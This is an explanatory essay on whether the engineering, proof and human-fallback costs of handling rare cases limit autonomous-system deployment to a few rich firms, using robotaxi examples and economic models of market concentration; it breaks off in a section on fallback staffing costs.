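# Does the cost of handling rare cases decide who can deploy autonomous systems?

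## What rare cases cost, and why autonomy makes them matter

An autonomous system is one whose output takes effect without a person checking it first. Examples include driverless taxis and some software agents, which are programs built on AI language models that carry out tasks such as issuing refunds or editing databases. A medical program that reported on a scan without a doctor reading the result would also be autonomous. All these systems face ordinary situations many times a day and rare ones occasionally. Making a system handle the rare ones costs money, and so does showing a regulator or a customer that it handles them. The open question is whether only a few rich firms can afford this.

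The number of firms that can deploy autonomous systems affects safety. A regulator who oversees four operators can station inspectors with each and read their engineering records. But suspending one operator may leave a city without a service it depends on, and a single software fault can affect much of the market at once. With four hundred operators, the regulator has to rely on standard tests, sampled inspections and penalties, and some of the firms will have very few safety staff.

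In autonomous deployment, a system acts without a person checking its output first. In assisted deployment, a person reviews the output and can stop or correct it, as when a programmer reads an AI tool's code before running it.

### The long tail

*Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, by Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, compares two encounters with a stop sign. In the first, the sign is on a fixed pole and a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. The driver stops, lets the person cross and goes on. In the second, the person is a road worker holding a portable pole, and the driver has to wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any respectable set of training data contains signs, poles and pedestrians, so the difficulty lies in how they are combined. Other rare cases are strange in themselves. Ed Olson, who runs the driverless-vehicle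 company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of a pedestrian carrying a disco ball.

Each of these situations is unlikely on a given trip, but there are so many kinds that a large fleet regularly encounters some of them. Together they are called the long tail of the system's inputs, after the thin end of a statistical distribution. Koopman compares collecting training data to buying a million lottery tickets. The sample will almost certainly not include the grand prize, even though the prize exists and matters most to the buyers. For a car, the equivalent of the grand prize is a severe crash.

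Whether a case is rare depends on what the system was trained on as well as on how often the case occurs in the world. People in bright yellow clothing are common on building sites, but Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting them, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

A firm can avoid some rare cases by restricting a system's operating domain, meaning the places, conditions or tasks its designers intend or regulators permit. For example, a driverless taxi service can stay off freeways, and an automated refund agent can pass every claim above a set sum to a clerk. Each restriction usually loses the firm some customers.

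### Counting in nines

Engineers often express reliability in nines. A nine is one tenfold cut in the failure rate, so 99% success is two nines and 99.9% is three. The figures look alike on paper and differ greatly at volume:

| Success rate | Nines | Failures in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 2 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 100 |
| 99.9999% | 6 | 1 |

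A system that gets 99.9% of tasks right will fail about once every ten days in an office that gives it 100 tasks a day, and about 1,000 times a day in a service that gives it a million. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, was providing over 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control*. If one ride in a thousand went badly wrong (an invented rate), that would be over 400 rides a week.

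The number of nines in a reliability figure means little unless we know which failures it counts and in what unit. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an average success rate counts a harmless formatting error and a deleted file equally. Aviation separates failures by severity. The American target cited in the paper is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which is nine nines per hour and covers only the worst kind of failure.

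### The person as backstop

If a system errs once in 100 tasks and a reviewer catches nine out of ten errors, one task in 1,000 ends badly. The reviewer has raised reliability from 99% to 99.9%. Without the reviewer, the system would have to err a tenth as often to get the same result. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues call the human reviewer a "reliability backstop". They argue that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. They attribute the wide use of imperfect AI coding assistants to the programmer who approves the output. But somebody has to pay the reviewer for every task, and saving that wage is much of the reason for wanting autonomy.

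On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, also barred Waymo's cars from freeways unless a person is ready to take over. The department cited Waymo cars repeatedly driving into active construction zones, including three that entered a work zone on Highway 101, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

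The regulator acted on one kind of rare case, even though Waymo claims to have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and said that the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Waymo already knew about this kind of case. It had paused freeway rides in May, filed a recall report in June that described more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones, and resumed service later in the year.

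Robotaxi companies also use a weaker backstop, the remote assistant. A safety driver watches the road the whole time and can step in unprompted, whereas a remote assistant usually steps in only when the car is uncertain what to do and requests help. This is still autonomous deployment under the definitions above, since nobody checks the car's ordinary decisions. For remote assistance to work, Koopman writes, the car must detect that it needs help, which is hard because machine learning tends to be overconfident in exactly the cases it has not been trained on. The assistant must then understand the situation, have the time and the controls to resolve it, and avoid mistakes that the car cannot correct, such as misjudging the colour of a traffic light.

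Software agents show a similar weakness in recognizing when they are failing, which they must do to call for help at the right moment. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks and asked each model after every task how confident it was. On simulated customer service, newer models were generally better at reporting higher confidence when they succeeded than when they failed. On a broader set of research and file-handling tasks, newer models were not noticeably better, and some of the newest were worse.

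### Three kinds of cost

Engineering cost is the money a firm spends on finding rare cases and making the system handle them. It tends to rise as the easy cases run out. Casado and Bornstein, two venture capital investors who interviewed dozens of machine-learning teams, wrote in *Taming the Tail* (2020) that developers may at some point need ten times more data for a twofold improvement. That figure is an impression gathered from practitioners about an older generation of systems, not a measured rate. Koopman similarly writes that driverless car companies have realised, after spending a few tens of billions of dollars, that there are too many rare cases to catch them all. Some fixes also fail. He cites a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

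Proof cost is the money a firm spends to show, at a stated confidence level, that failures are rare enough. The firm has to pay it even if the system is already safe. Deaths and injuries are rare relative to the miles people drive, so a fleet has to cover a very long distance before its crash record provides much evidence of its safety. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a study of this problem.

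Legal minimums can be far lower. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that a maker of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying to deploy them. For heavy vehicles, each figure is 500,000. Ten test cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover the light-vehicle total in 100 days, and Waymo's fleet, at over four million miles a week, drives that far in about four hours. The mileage alone would hardly keep a small firm out. California also requires a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use, which is probably the larger expense.

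Fallback cost is the running cost of the people and procedures that take over when the system cannot cope. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. Each agent must cover fewer cars on the road than that, since some are always parked or charging, but still far more than the one car per driver at an ordinary taxi firm. Koopman asks whether companies can employ few enough assistants to make the service profitable while still handling rare cases safely. Pressure for stricter safety measures may raise the cost. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven American operators in 2026, concluded that a car with nobody behind the wheel needs much stricter remote-assistance safeguards than one with a human backup.

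### What a firm pays once and what it keeps paying

A large firm's clearest advantage is that it can spread large one-time costs over more rides. In an invented example, a firm spends $1 billion on engineering and proof before its first ride, then $2 a ride on fallback. The initial spending comes to $100 a ride over 10 million rides and $2 a ride over 500 million, while the fallback cost stays at $2. If all the spending were per ride, a small firm could match a large one's cost per ride. The initial $1 billion is also largely a sunk cost, which the firm cannot recover if it leaves the market, because nobody will buy its test miles.

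Fallback is a recurring cost. A big fleet may have a small advantage, because calls for help average out over many cars and fewer assistants sit idle. It loses that advantage when a power cut leaves hundreds of cars needing help at once, and Koopman urges companies to plan their staffing for such surges.

Engineering costs are harder to classify as one-time or recurring. A software fix made for one car can be copied cheaply to the whole fleet, so the firm pays for it once. But roads and habits change, and new places bring new rare cases. Casado and Bornstein separate problems that one model can solve for nearly all customers from problems that differ by customer or region, such as choosing playlists for a music streaming company that needed a separate model for each country. Casado and Bornstein think the setting matters fairly little for driving. Koopman is less sure, and his examples are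 very local: chairs that residents put out to reserve parking spaces, and the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns across oncoming traffic just as the light goes green. If his doubts are justified, a driverless-car firm pays part of its engineering costs again in every city.

The cost of proving a system safe is partly one-time and partly recurring. A firm can prove a system once for one operating domain, but it needs new evidence for a new domain or a substantial redesign, and sometimes after a run of failures. Before Waymo returns to California's freeways, it must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

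### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the extent to which deployment is limited to a few firms, and the simplest way to measure it is to count them. In early 2025, according to Movemnt's *Autonomous vehicles logged 4 million test miles on California roads in 2024*, 31 companies held California permits to test with a safety driver, six could test without one, and three could offer their technology commercially. The sharp drop from 31 to six fits the idea that rare cases are expensive, but it would also happen if most of the 31 were at an early stage or did not want to run a taxi service.

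A count also ignores size. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) takes it into account by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding up the results. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) works through a market of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20%:

30² + 30² + 20² + 20² = 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600

A market with only one firm scores 10,000, and one split among many small equal firms scores close to zero. American competition authorities generally call a market moderately concentrated if it scores between 1,000 and 1,800, and highly concentrated above that. If one firm has 90% of the market and ten others have 1% each, the market scores 8,110, which makes it far more concentrated than the one with four firms. The score also depends on the market's boundaries. Ten robotaxi companies of equal size would score 1,000 nationally,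 but if each worked alone in its own city, every passenger would face a monopoly.

The index also depends on whether one counts the firms that build systems or the firms that deploy them. A builder develops the system, while a deployer puts it to work and answers to the people it serves. Waymo does both. With software agents, the roles are usually separate. The 15 models that Rabanser and colleagues tested came from only three companies (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic), but any business can set up a customer-service agent on such a model. If three builders of equal size supplied a thousand equal deployers, the index would be about 3,333 for building and 10 for deploying. The roles may also separate in driverless cars. The March 2025 list in the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* includes Nvidia, Qualcomm and Valeo, which sell chips and parts to vehicle makers.

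When the builder and the deployer are separate, they also split the costs. The builder pays for most of the engineering, the deployer hires the staff who take over when the agent fails, and either may have to supply proof. A regulator who counted only deployers would see a thousand independent businesses and could miss that a flaw in one model affects a third of them.

There are three main views on what decides who can deploy autonomous systems. The first is that handling rare cases costs so much, and requires so much of that money up front, that only a few rich firms can deploy them. The second is that firms can share these costs, copy what earlier firms learned, or avoid much of the expense by choosing a narrow operating domain. The third is that barriers that have little to do with rare cases decide who deploys.

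## The view that rare-case costs leave the field to a few rich firms

Investors at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued for this view in two essays. Economists studying other industries have modeled when high costs leave a market with few firms.

### The investors' argument

Casado and Bornstein explain their figure of ten times the data for a twofold improvement by arguing that, as a firm collects more data, the benefit of each further item falls much faster than its cost. If a twofold improvement meant half as many failures, adding one nine of reliability (a tenfold cut in failures) would take a little over three halvings and about 2,100 times as much data. They wrote of a "subjective" improvement, though, so this calculation gives only a rough idea of how quickly the data requirement would grow.

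Casado and Wang (2023), in *The Economic Case for Generative AI and Foundation Models*, imagine a cherry-picking robot that might cost $20 million to bring to 80% accuracy, $200 million to bring to 90%, and $1 billion to bring to 95%. Failures halve at each step, from 20 cherries in 100 to ten and then five, while the cost rises tenfold and then fivefold. If every further halving also cost five times as much, 99% accuracy would cost about $42 billion. Andrej Karpathy, who once led AI at Tesla, describes a slower increase in his "march of nines", in which each added nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work.

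A small firm can avoid the engineering cost by paying people to handle the rare cases, but Casado and Wang think firms that do this often get stuck relying on them. In their account, a startup automates the common cases and hires staff for the rest. Further automation proves difficult, and its early investors care more about growth than margins, so it hires more staff instead. By the time it can raise a large sum, it has built the whole organisation around those employees. It may still become a sizeable company, but it has replaced a one-time engineering cost with a fallback cost that grows with every customer.

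They treat driverless cars as the extreme case because mistakes are dangerous, the cars often need human oversight, and they compete with human drivers, who are very good at handling odd situations. They write that after an estimated $75 billion of investment, general driverless cars had "largely become an endeavor of large public companies", which either started the projects or bought them. They make an exception for narrower uses such as trucking and well-defined campus routes. They are much more optimistic about generative AI, partly because a person who asks for a picture or some code judges the result and can ask again. That reason applies to assisted deployment, but not to an agent that issues refunds with nobody checking.

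The dollar figures are investors' illustrations, not measurements. Nobody built the three robots, and the essays qualify the numbers with "may", "could" and "might". Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, and the 2023 essay uses the poor economics of older AI to encourage people to found companies based on newer AI. Casado and Wang also doubt that heavy spending protects a firm, since imitators may catch up for a fraction of the cost.

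The essays also leave out a step, because a high cost alone does not limit a market to a few firms. In a large enough market, many firms could each recover a billion dollars. Whether they can depends on how much customers spend and how hard the firms compete.

### When the entry threshold is expensive

An entry threshold is the minimum reliability that the law or the public requires before a firm may deploy. Let F be the cost to a firm of meeting this threshold and proving that it has done so. The Cournot model, a standard model of competition, gives the number of firms that can afford F. In this model, each firm chooses how much to supply, and the price settles at the level where customers buy the total.

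Sheldon (2008), in *The Biotechnology Sector*, works through a version in which customers spend a fixed total, S, whatever the price. With N identical firms, the reasoning goes as follows:

- The price settles at N/(N − 1) times the running cost of a unit. With two firms that is double the running cost, and with ten it is about 11% above it.
- At that price, profit makes up 1/N of every dollar of sales.
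- Each firm has sales of S/N, so it earns S/N² before paying for entry.
- Firms keep entering until that profit only just covers F, which happens at N = √(S/F).

Suppose customers spend $10 billion over the period in which a firm has to recover its entry cost. If entry costs $100 million, the market can support √100, or ten, firms. Each earns $100 million, which just covers its entry cost. If an eleventh firm entered, each would earn about $83 million, less than it spent to enter. If entry costs $2.5 billion, the market can support √4, or two, firms.

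The number of firms falls more slowly than the entry cost rises. In this example, the entry cost rose 25-fold and the number of firms fell to a fifth, because the remaining firms charge more and so can recover a higher entry cost.

The table below uses the cherry-picking robot to show what a stricter threshold could do. It assumes that a regulator sets the required accuracy, that Casado and Wang's hypothetical costs are right, and that customers spend $10 billion. The last column uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index.

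| Accuracy required | Entry cost | Firms | Price above running cost | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $20 million | 22 | 5% | 455 |
| 90% | $200 million | 7 | 17% | 1,429 |
| 95% | $1 billion | 3 | 50% | 3,333 |

Raising the requirement from 80% to 95% moves the market from unconcentrated to highly concentrated by the American authorities' standards, even though no firms have merged or behaved unfairly.

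The exact number of firms depends on assumptions that real markets will not meet. Sheldon notes that if identical firms undercut one another until price equals running cost, only one can survive, however small F is. If products differ enough for customers to have favourites, firms compete less on price and more of them survive. The direction of the effect is more reliable. Polo (2019), in *Entry games and free entry equilibria*, reviews a wide range of models and finds that profit per firm falls as the number of firms rises under very general conditions. So a higher entry cost, relative to the size of the market, leaves room for fewer firms.

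This kind of concentration declines as the market grows. If entry costs $2.5 billion, ten firms could survive once customers spent $250 billion. To defend the first view on the threshold alone, a supporter must argue that the market will stay small compared with the cost of entry, or that the required reliability will keep rising.

F also includes proof costs. Sheldon describes two ways in which strict approval rules favour large firms in a comparable case, the approval of genetically modified crops. Firms with experience of similar procedures win more of the early approvals, but this advantage fades as others learn. The cost of the procedure also reduces the number of firms that seek approval, and this effect lasts. According to figures he cites, six firms accounted for over 80% of American trials of such crops after 1998. Large firms were also buying smaller ones for their patents and seed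 lines, so the rules were not the only cause.

### When customers reward the best product

A market can also concentrate without any threshold, through escalation, in which rivals spend more and more on quality because customers favour the best product. The theory comes from Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (2007; first published 1991). Economists call this spending an endogenous sunk cost because firms choose how much to spend. A licence fee, by contrast, is the same for every firm, whatever its strategy.

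In a small market, improving the product may not be profitable. As the market grows, the customers that a better product would win are worth more, so every firm spends more on quality. That spending uses up the revenue that would otherwise have supported additional firms, so the number of firms doesn't grow with the market.

Ellickson (2000), in *Vertical Product Differentiation and Competition in the Supermarket Industry*, describes Sutton's model, which has three stages. Firms decide whether to enter, then choose a quality level and pay for it, then compete for customers as in the Cournot model. The important number, γ (gamma), measures how quickly the cost of quality rises. In a large market, making the product 1% better raises a firm's sunk cost by about γ%.

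A firm gains more from improving its product when it has more rivals, because a firm with a small share of the market has many more of its rivals' customers to win. For small changes, a 1% better product raises a firm's profit, before the cost of quality, by 2(N − 1)²/N per cent, where N is the number of firms. That is about 16% with ten firms and only 1% with two.

Suppose γ is 2 and there are ten firms. A 1% improvement costs 2% more and promises 16% more profit, so every firm makes it. Because they all do, nobody gains any customers, and they all have higher costs to recover. Some leave, or foresee the loss and never enter. The process stops when the gain from a further improvement no longer exceeds its cost, which happens at

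2(N − 1)²/N = γ

and solving for N gives the largest number of firms that a very large market can support:

N = 1 + γ/4 + ¼√(γ² + 8γ)

Ellickson derives this limit, and the equation in Sheldon's paper reduces to it when the market is very large. The limit does not depend on market size, S. When γ is 2, the limit is about 2.6, so only two firms can cover their costs. If the market grew tenfold, spending per firm would also grow about tenfold, and the market would still support only two firms.

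The formula sets an upper limit on the number of firms but does not predict the actual number. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, points out that the corresponding minimum concentration could be quite low, and a market can end up far more concentrated than that.

Escalation also starts only once a market reaches a certain size. Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, run Sutton's model with γ at 2 and an entry cost of 101. The number of firms follows the square-root formula until total customer spending reaches about 1,000, when there are just over three. Past that point, firms start to invest in quality, and their number slowly falls as the market grows. Prices rise, but quality rises faster, so customers get more quality for each dollar. If a driverless taxi market worked this way, passengers might benefit from concentration through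 safer cars. The simulation leaves out any harm from depending on two or three firms.

### Steeper costs mean weaker escalation

Sutton's model has a consequence that cuts against the simple story. A high γ means that each extra dollar buys less quality, as the investors say happens with rare cases. But a higher γ allows more firms to survive:

| γ | Rise in sunk cost for 1% better quality | Limit on the number of firms |
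|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 2% | 2.6 |
| 10 | about 10% | 6.9 |
| 20 | about 20% | 11.9 |

Firms stop competing on quality sooner when improving it is very expensive. If a huge budget buys only a slightly better product, the richest firm cannot use its money to pull far ahead, and firms with smaller budgets can still compete. Firms therefore spend less, which Ellickson describes as letting more of them "fit" into the market.

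In a simpler model, which Polo takes from the economist Schmalensee, prices are fixed and firms compete only through advertising. If customers respond weakly to advertising, the number of firms grows without limit as the market grows. If they respond strongly, the number of firms cannot exceed r/(r − 1), where r measures the strength of the response. This limit is eleven firms when r is 1.1, three when it is 1.5 and two when it is 2.

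For a system that faces rare cases, the number of firms the market can support depends heavily on how customers judge quality. Suppose raising the robot's accuracy from 80% to 90% multiplies its cost by ten. A farmer who has to deal with every failure might call the second robot twice as good, because it fails half as often. In that case γ is about 3.3, and the market has room for three firms. If the farmer counts only the cherries picked, the second robot is 12.5% better, so γ is about 20 and there is room for eleven firms. Both results come from applying Sutton's formula to invented costs, so they show only how far the answer can move when the engineering stays the same.

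Passengers in driverless taxis may be more like the farmer who counts cherries, at least for the rarest failures. Hardly any passenger will ever be in a serious crash, so few can tell from experience whether a service has four nines of reliability or five, and they may choose by price and waiting time instead. A well-publicised accident could change that quickly, and so could an insurer or a regulator that published comparable safety records. A business that buys software agents can notice the difference more easily, since it sees thousands of results and pays for the mistakes.

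Steeply rising costs concentrate a market mainly by making a required threshold expensive to reach, not by causing firms to escalate their spending. If a regulator demands five nines, a firm has to pay for the fifth even if the money achieves little, and the steeper the curve, the fewer firms can pay. Without such a demand, a steep curve is a reason to stop at four. The robot example is about a threshold, since Casado and Wang discuss the money needed to reach "adequate levels of accuracy". It gives no reason to expect firms that reach an adequate level to keep outspending one another until most of them fail.

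Sutton later extended the theory to research spending. In this version, Sheldon explains, escalation concentrates a whole industry only if progress on one line of research wins customers from the others. If the lines are separate and customers do not treat the products as substitutes, an industry can have many firms even when they spend heavily on research. Two driverless taxi services in the same city compete for the same riders, but a program that reads chest scans takes no customers from an agent that handles refunds. Even intense escalation within each of those markets could therefore leave many firms across AI as a whole.

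### How Sutton's predictions fared

Economists have tested the theory on ordinary industries, mostly by comparing markets of different sizes. If the theory is right, concentration should fall towards zero as market size increases where firms cannot buy an advantage in quality, but level off above zero where they can. Sutton's own evidence came from twenty food and drink markets in six countries.

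In *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, Robinson and Chiang (1996) compared markets with and without heavy spending on advertising or research and found support for most of Sutton's predictions. Minimum concentration was lower in markets without such spending and fell faster as those markets grew.

Ellickson compared American supermarket chains, which compete by building larger stores with a wider choice of goods, with small grocery shops, which compete mostly on location. He estimated the lowest combined share that the four largest firms would have in a city of a given size. For supermarkets it stayed above 30% even in the largest cities, while for small groceries it fell below 10%. The supermarket figure was stable between 1972 and 1998, although the leading chains changed a good deal. Their large shares did not come from dividing cities into separate territories, because the leaders put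 their stores near one another and competed for the same shoppers. *Testing for Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Retail Industry*, a study of Chile, similarly found that supermarket concentration did not vary with market size, while concentration in trades less likely to see escalation fell as markets grew.

The research version of the theory has had less testing. Marín Uribe and Siotis (2002), in *Innovation and Market Structure*, measured research spending in narrowly defined markets within the chemical industry and reported strong support for both the original theory and the extension. In *Technological concentrations*, a Times Higher Education review of Sutton's second book, the reviewer admired the book's clarity but thought Sutton ran into problems when matching neat theories with messy evidence.

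The early film industry may be the closest historical parallel to a technology race. In the 1900s European producers at times supplied half of the American market, but by 1920 their films had almost disappeared from it. Bakker, in *The Decline and Fall of the European Film Industry*, links this change to escalating sunk costs while the American market was growing fast. Eight surviving companies then dominated international production and distribution. Bakker's interpretation of one episode is weaker evidence than a comparison across many markets, but the episode does show that Europe's leading producers lost their position within about 20 years.

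These tests support the idea that escalation limits the number of firms in some industries, but none of them involved autonomous systems. The supermarket result may not transfer, because shoppers can see a supermarket's range of goods on every visit, while reliability in rare cases is much harder for a customer to see.

One finding on sunk costs points towards more firms. In *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries*, Lieberman studied 31 chemical products that varied little between producers. The number of producers rose with the size of the market, as the square-root model would suggest, according to an account in UCLA Anderson Review. But after Lieberman allowed for market size and the cost of entry, products with higher sunk costs relative to running costs had more producers. The likely reason is that a firm that cannot recover what it spent to enter has little to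 gain by leaving, so it stays as long as its income covers its running costs. A driverless-car company that has already paid for its engineering is in much the same position, provided that its rides bring in more than they cost to run.

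## The view that these costs can be shared, copied or avoided

In the models above, every firm pays for its own engineering and its own proof. In practice, a firm might copy what others have learned, buy a system from a builder, choose a narrower operating domain, or pay people to handle what its system cannot. If any of these lowers the cost of entry, the market can support more firms under the square-root formula.

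### Copying the leader

Casado and Wang argue that rising costs can work against whoever is ahead. Leaders spend heavily on research, while fast followers use what the leaders learned to catch up for a fraction of the cost. Knowledge of rare cases spreads easily. Anyone who read Waymo's June recall report learned, without doing any driving of their own, that closed work zones needed testing.

Economists call it a spillover when knowledge that one firm paid for lowers another firm's costs. Suppose a leader in the $10 billion market from the robot example spends $1 billion to reach 95% accuracy, and followers reach it for $250 million each. If every firm paid the lower sum, the market would have room for six firms instead of three. But six firms would earn about $278 million each, so the leader would lose money unless it had earned the rest of its $1 billion before the followers arrived. A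 firm that foresees this may wait for another firm to go first.

Senyuta and Žigić (2012), in *Managing Spillovers*, add copying to Sutton's model of escalation. In their version, the quality of a firm's product is its own work plus a share, s, of the work of each rival. Take ten equal firms, with γ at 2 and s at 25%:

- A firm gets a quarter of the work of nine rivals for free, which is 2.25 times what it does itself. Its own work makes up only 31% of its product, so doing 1% more improves the product by 0.31%.
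- Each rival copies a quarter of that extra work, which improves the rival's product by 0.08%. The firm's lead is therefore 0.23%.
- Without copying, 1% more work would have given a 1% lead and about 16% more profit. A lead of 0.23% gives about 3.7% more profit.
- The extra work still raises the firm's spending on quality by 2%, so escalation continues, but with a weaker incentive. If rivals could copy half, the gain would be about 1.5% and the firms would stop.

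For any number of firms, N, doing 1% more work raises profit by

2(N − 1)²(1 − s) / (N(1 + (N − 1)s)) per cent.

Without copying, this gain keeps growing as more rivals enter, so escalation eventually starts to push firms out. With copying, the gain cannot exceed 2(1 − s)/s per cent, however many firms enter. At 50% copying, that ceiling is 2%, which equals the cost of the extra work when γ is 2, so the number of firms can grow with the market. In general, the limit on the number of firms disappears once s reaches 2/(2 + γ).

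| Share of each rival's work that a firm can copy | Limit on the number of firms (γ = 2) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6 |
| 25% | 4.1 |
| 40% | 8.7 |
| 50% or more | none |

If quality is more expensive to improve, less copying is needed to remove the limit. The limit disappears at about 17% copying when γ is 10 and at 9% when γ is 20.

Senyuta and Žigić also find that copying reduces total research spending. In a very large market with γ at 2, their equations imply that the industry spends 38% of its sales on quality if nobody can copy, and 12% if firms can copy 40%. The same equations imply that quality is about 23% higher with 40% copying than with none, because each firm adds its rivals' improvements to its own. This gain assumes that rivals' improvements add up. If two driverless-car firms have both solved work zones, they have duplicated their effort, and neither gains from copying the other.

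Those who expect concentration can reply that firms will protect what they know by keeping it secret, making products hard to take apart, or paying key engineers more to stay. Senyuta and Žigić also model firms that can buy such protection, which doubles the cost of quality in their main example. No firm pays for it when rivals could otherwise copy 20%. At higher levels of copying, all of them do, and the limit returns to about 2.6 firms. Steep costs make protection attractive at lower levels of copying, because they leave more rivals in the market to guard against.

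Driverless-vehicle companies are secretive about some of their operations. All seven that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to reveal how often remote staff help their vehicles, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) called details of remote operations at Aurora, a driverless-truck company, "highly sensitive proprietary commercial information". The firms may also have wanted to avoid bad publicity, so their silence is only weak evidence that they fear imitators.

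Regulators could also cancel the benefit of copying. In *Regulatory Versus Natural Endogenous Sunk Costs*, Pham and VanHoose propose that a captured regulator, one that serves the firms it is supposed to supervise, raises minimum quality standards as the market grows. Followers would then face a higher standard just as copying made the old one cheaper to meet. Both this theory and Sutton's predict no connection between market size and concentration, so that pattern alone cannot show which is at work.

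### Buying from a builder

A builder can also choose to sell its engineering. Suppose one builder in the $10 billion market spends $1 billion on a system and recovers the money through a fee on each ride, set at 10% of sales. Besides the fee, a deployer then pays only for depots, permits and staff, say $20 million. The market has room for 22 deployers, and a small one pays the same fee per ride as a large one. If three firms had each developed their own system, together they would have spent $3 billion on engineering.

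Casado and Bornstein described an early form of this sharing in 2020. AI teams hoped that large pre-trained models would let them serve each customer with only a little extra training, but few companies used such models heavily, partly because they were expensive to run. Businesses now routinely build software agents on models they buy. Sharing can also improve quality. Casado and Bornstein cite a team that wrote product descriptions with seven separate models, for categories such as furniture, fashion and cars. A single system with a shared core was twice as accurate and cheaper to run.

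Firms can also divide the work in other ways. According to *100,000 robotaxi rides from the company you've never heard of* (Koetsier, 2026), Avride, a smaller developer of driverless cars, had completed more than 100,000 rides in Dallas through Uber's network by November 2026.

Proof that a system is safe is harder to buy than the engineering behind it. A builder can show once that its software detects pedestrians or brakes in time, and every deployer can use that evidence. But safety also depends on the deployer's streets, maintenance and staff. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. A deployer that licensed the software but employed its own remote assistants would need its own evidence that they give good advice.

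How much licensing helps could depend on how much of the safety proof each deployer has to repeat. Suppose proving the system safe costs $200 million. If the builder's evidence covers every deployer, licensing fees rise by only 2% of sales. If each deployer must pay half of that $200 million again, its entry cost rises from $20 million to $120 million, and the market has room for nine deployers instead of 22.

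The main objection to licensing is that it moves concentration from deployers to builders. A single builder could raise its fee until it took most of the profit, refuse to license a firm it disliked, or start a competing service. Escalation may also be stronger among builders than among taxi services, because deployers can judge reliability better than passengers can. Passengers could therefore choose among several companies, but those companies might all use the same system.

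### Narrowing the operating domain

Narrowing the operating domain helps most when rare cases cluster in a small part of the work. Suppose a robotaxi service makes a million trips a month and meets 1,000 rare cases that it cannot handle. Of these, 900 occur on the 200,000 trips that involve heavy rain or roadworks. The firm stops offering those trips:

| | All trips | Without rain and roadworks |
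|---|---|---|
| Trips | 1,000,000 | 800,000 |
| Rare cases | 1,000 | 100 |
| Frequency | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 8,000 |

Suppose a company avoids rare cases by giving up 20% of its demand, and its failure rate falls almost tenfold without it solving any of them. In the square-root formula, the number of firms a market can support is the square root of the ratio of customer spending to entry cost, so avoiding rare cases leaves room for more firms whenever the entry cost falls by a larger proportion than spending. If spending falls from $10 billion to $8 billion and the entry cost from $1 billion to $320 million, the market can support five firms instead of three.

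Narrowing helps much less if rare cases are spread evenly. Dropping 20% of trips would then remove 20% of the rare cases, and the rate would stay at one in 1,000. Casado and Bornstein say narrowing works best when a problem has a "fat head", meaning common cases provide most of the value. They call a problem long-tailed if a random input has at least a 50% chance of being in the tail. A firm that dropped the whole tail would then lose at least half of its work.

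Sometimes a firm can restrict inputs without turning anyone away. Casado and Bornstein mention that LinkedIn supposedly had 17,000 entries related to IBM until it added auto-complete, which steers users towards a standard name. A firm can also split a problem into smaller ones. Engineers at the internet company Cloudflare struggled to use one model to detect automated visitors to websites, because there were hundreds of types of visitor. They sorted the types into six or seven categories and trained a model for each.

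A car has less control over what it meets. Rain can start halfway through a trip, and roadworks can appear overnight, so even a narrow service needs a safe response to conditions outside its domain. The service may also lose more than the 20% of trips it declines, because a passenger who cannot rely on it in the rain may use another company's app all year. People who expect concentration can therefore accept that there will be many narrow services and still predict that only a few rich firms will offer a general one.

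### Falling back on people

A firm can instead leave rare cases to its staff and pay for them one at a time. If the staff are always busy, the cost per task is the share of tasks handed over, multiplied by the time per handover and the wage. The table uses a cost of $2.50 per handover, which assumes five minutes of work at $30 an hour. The last two columns show what a firm would save by cutting handovers to a tenth of their current level.

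| Tasks handed over | Cost per task | Saving on 10 million tasks | Saving on 1 billion tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2.50 | $22.5 million | $2.25 billion |
| 10% | 25 cents | $2.25 million | $225 million |
| 1% | 2.5 cents | $225,000 | $22.5 million |
| 0.1% | 0.25 cents | $22,500 | $2.25 million |

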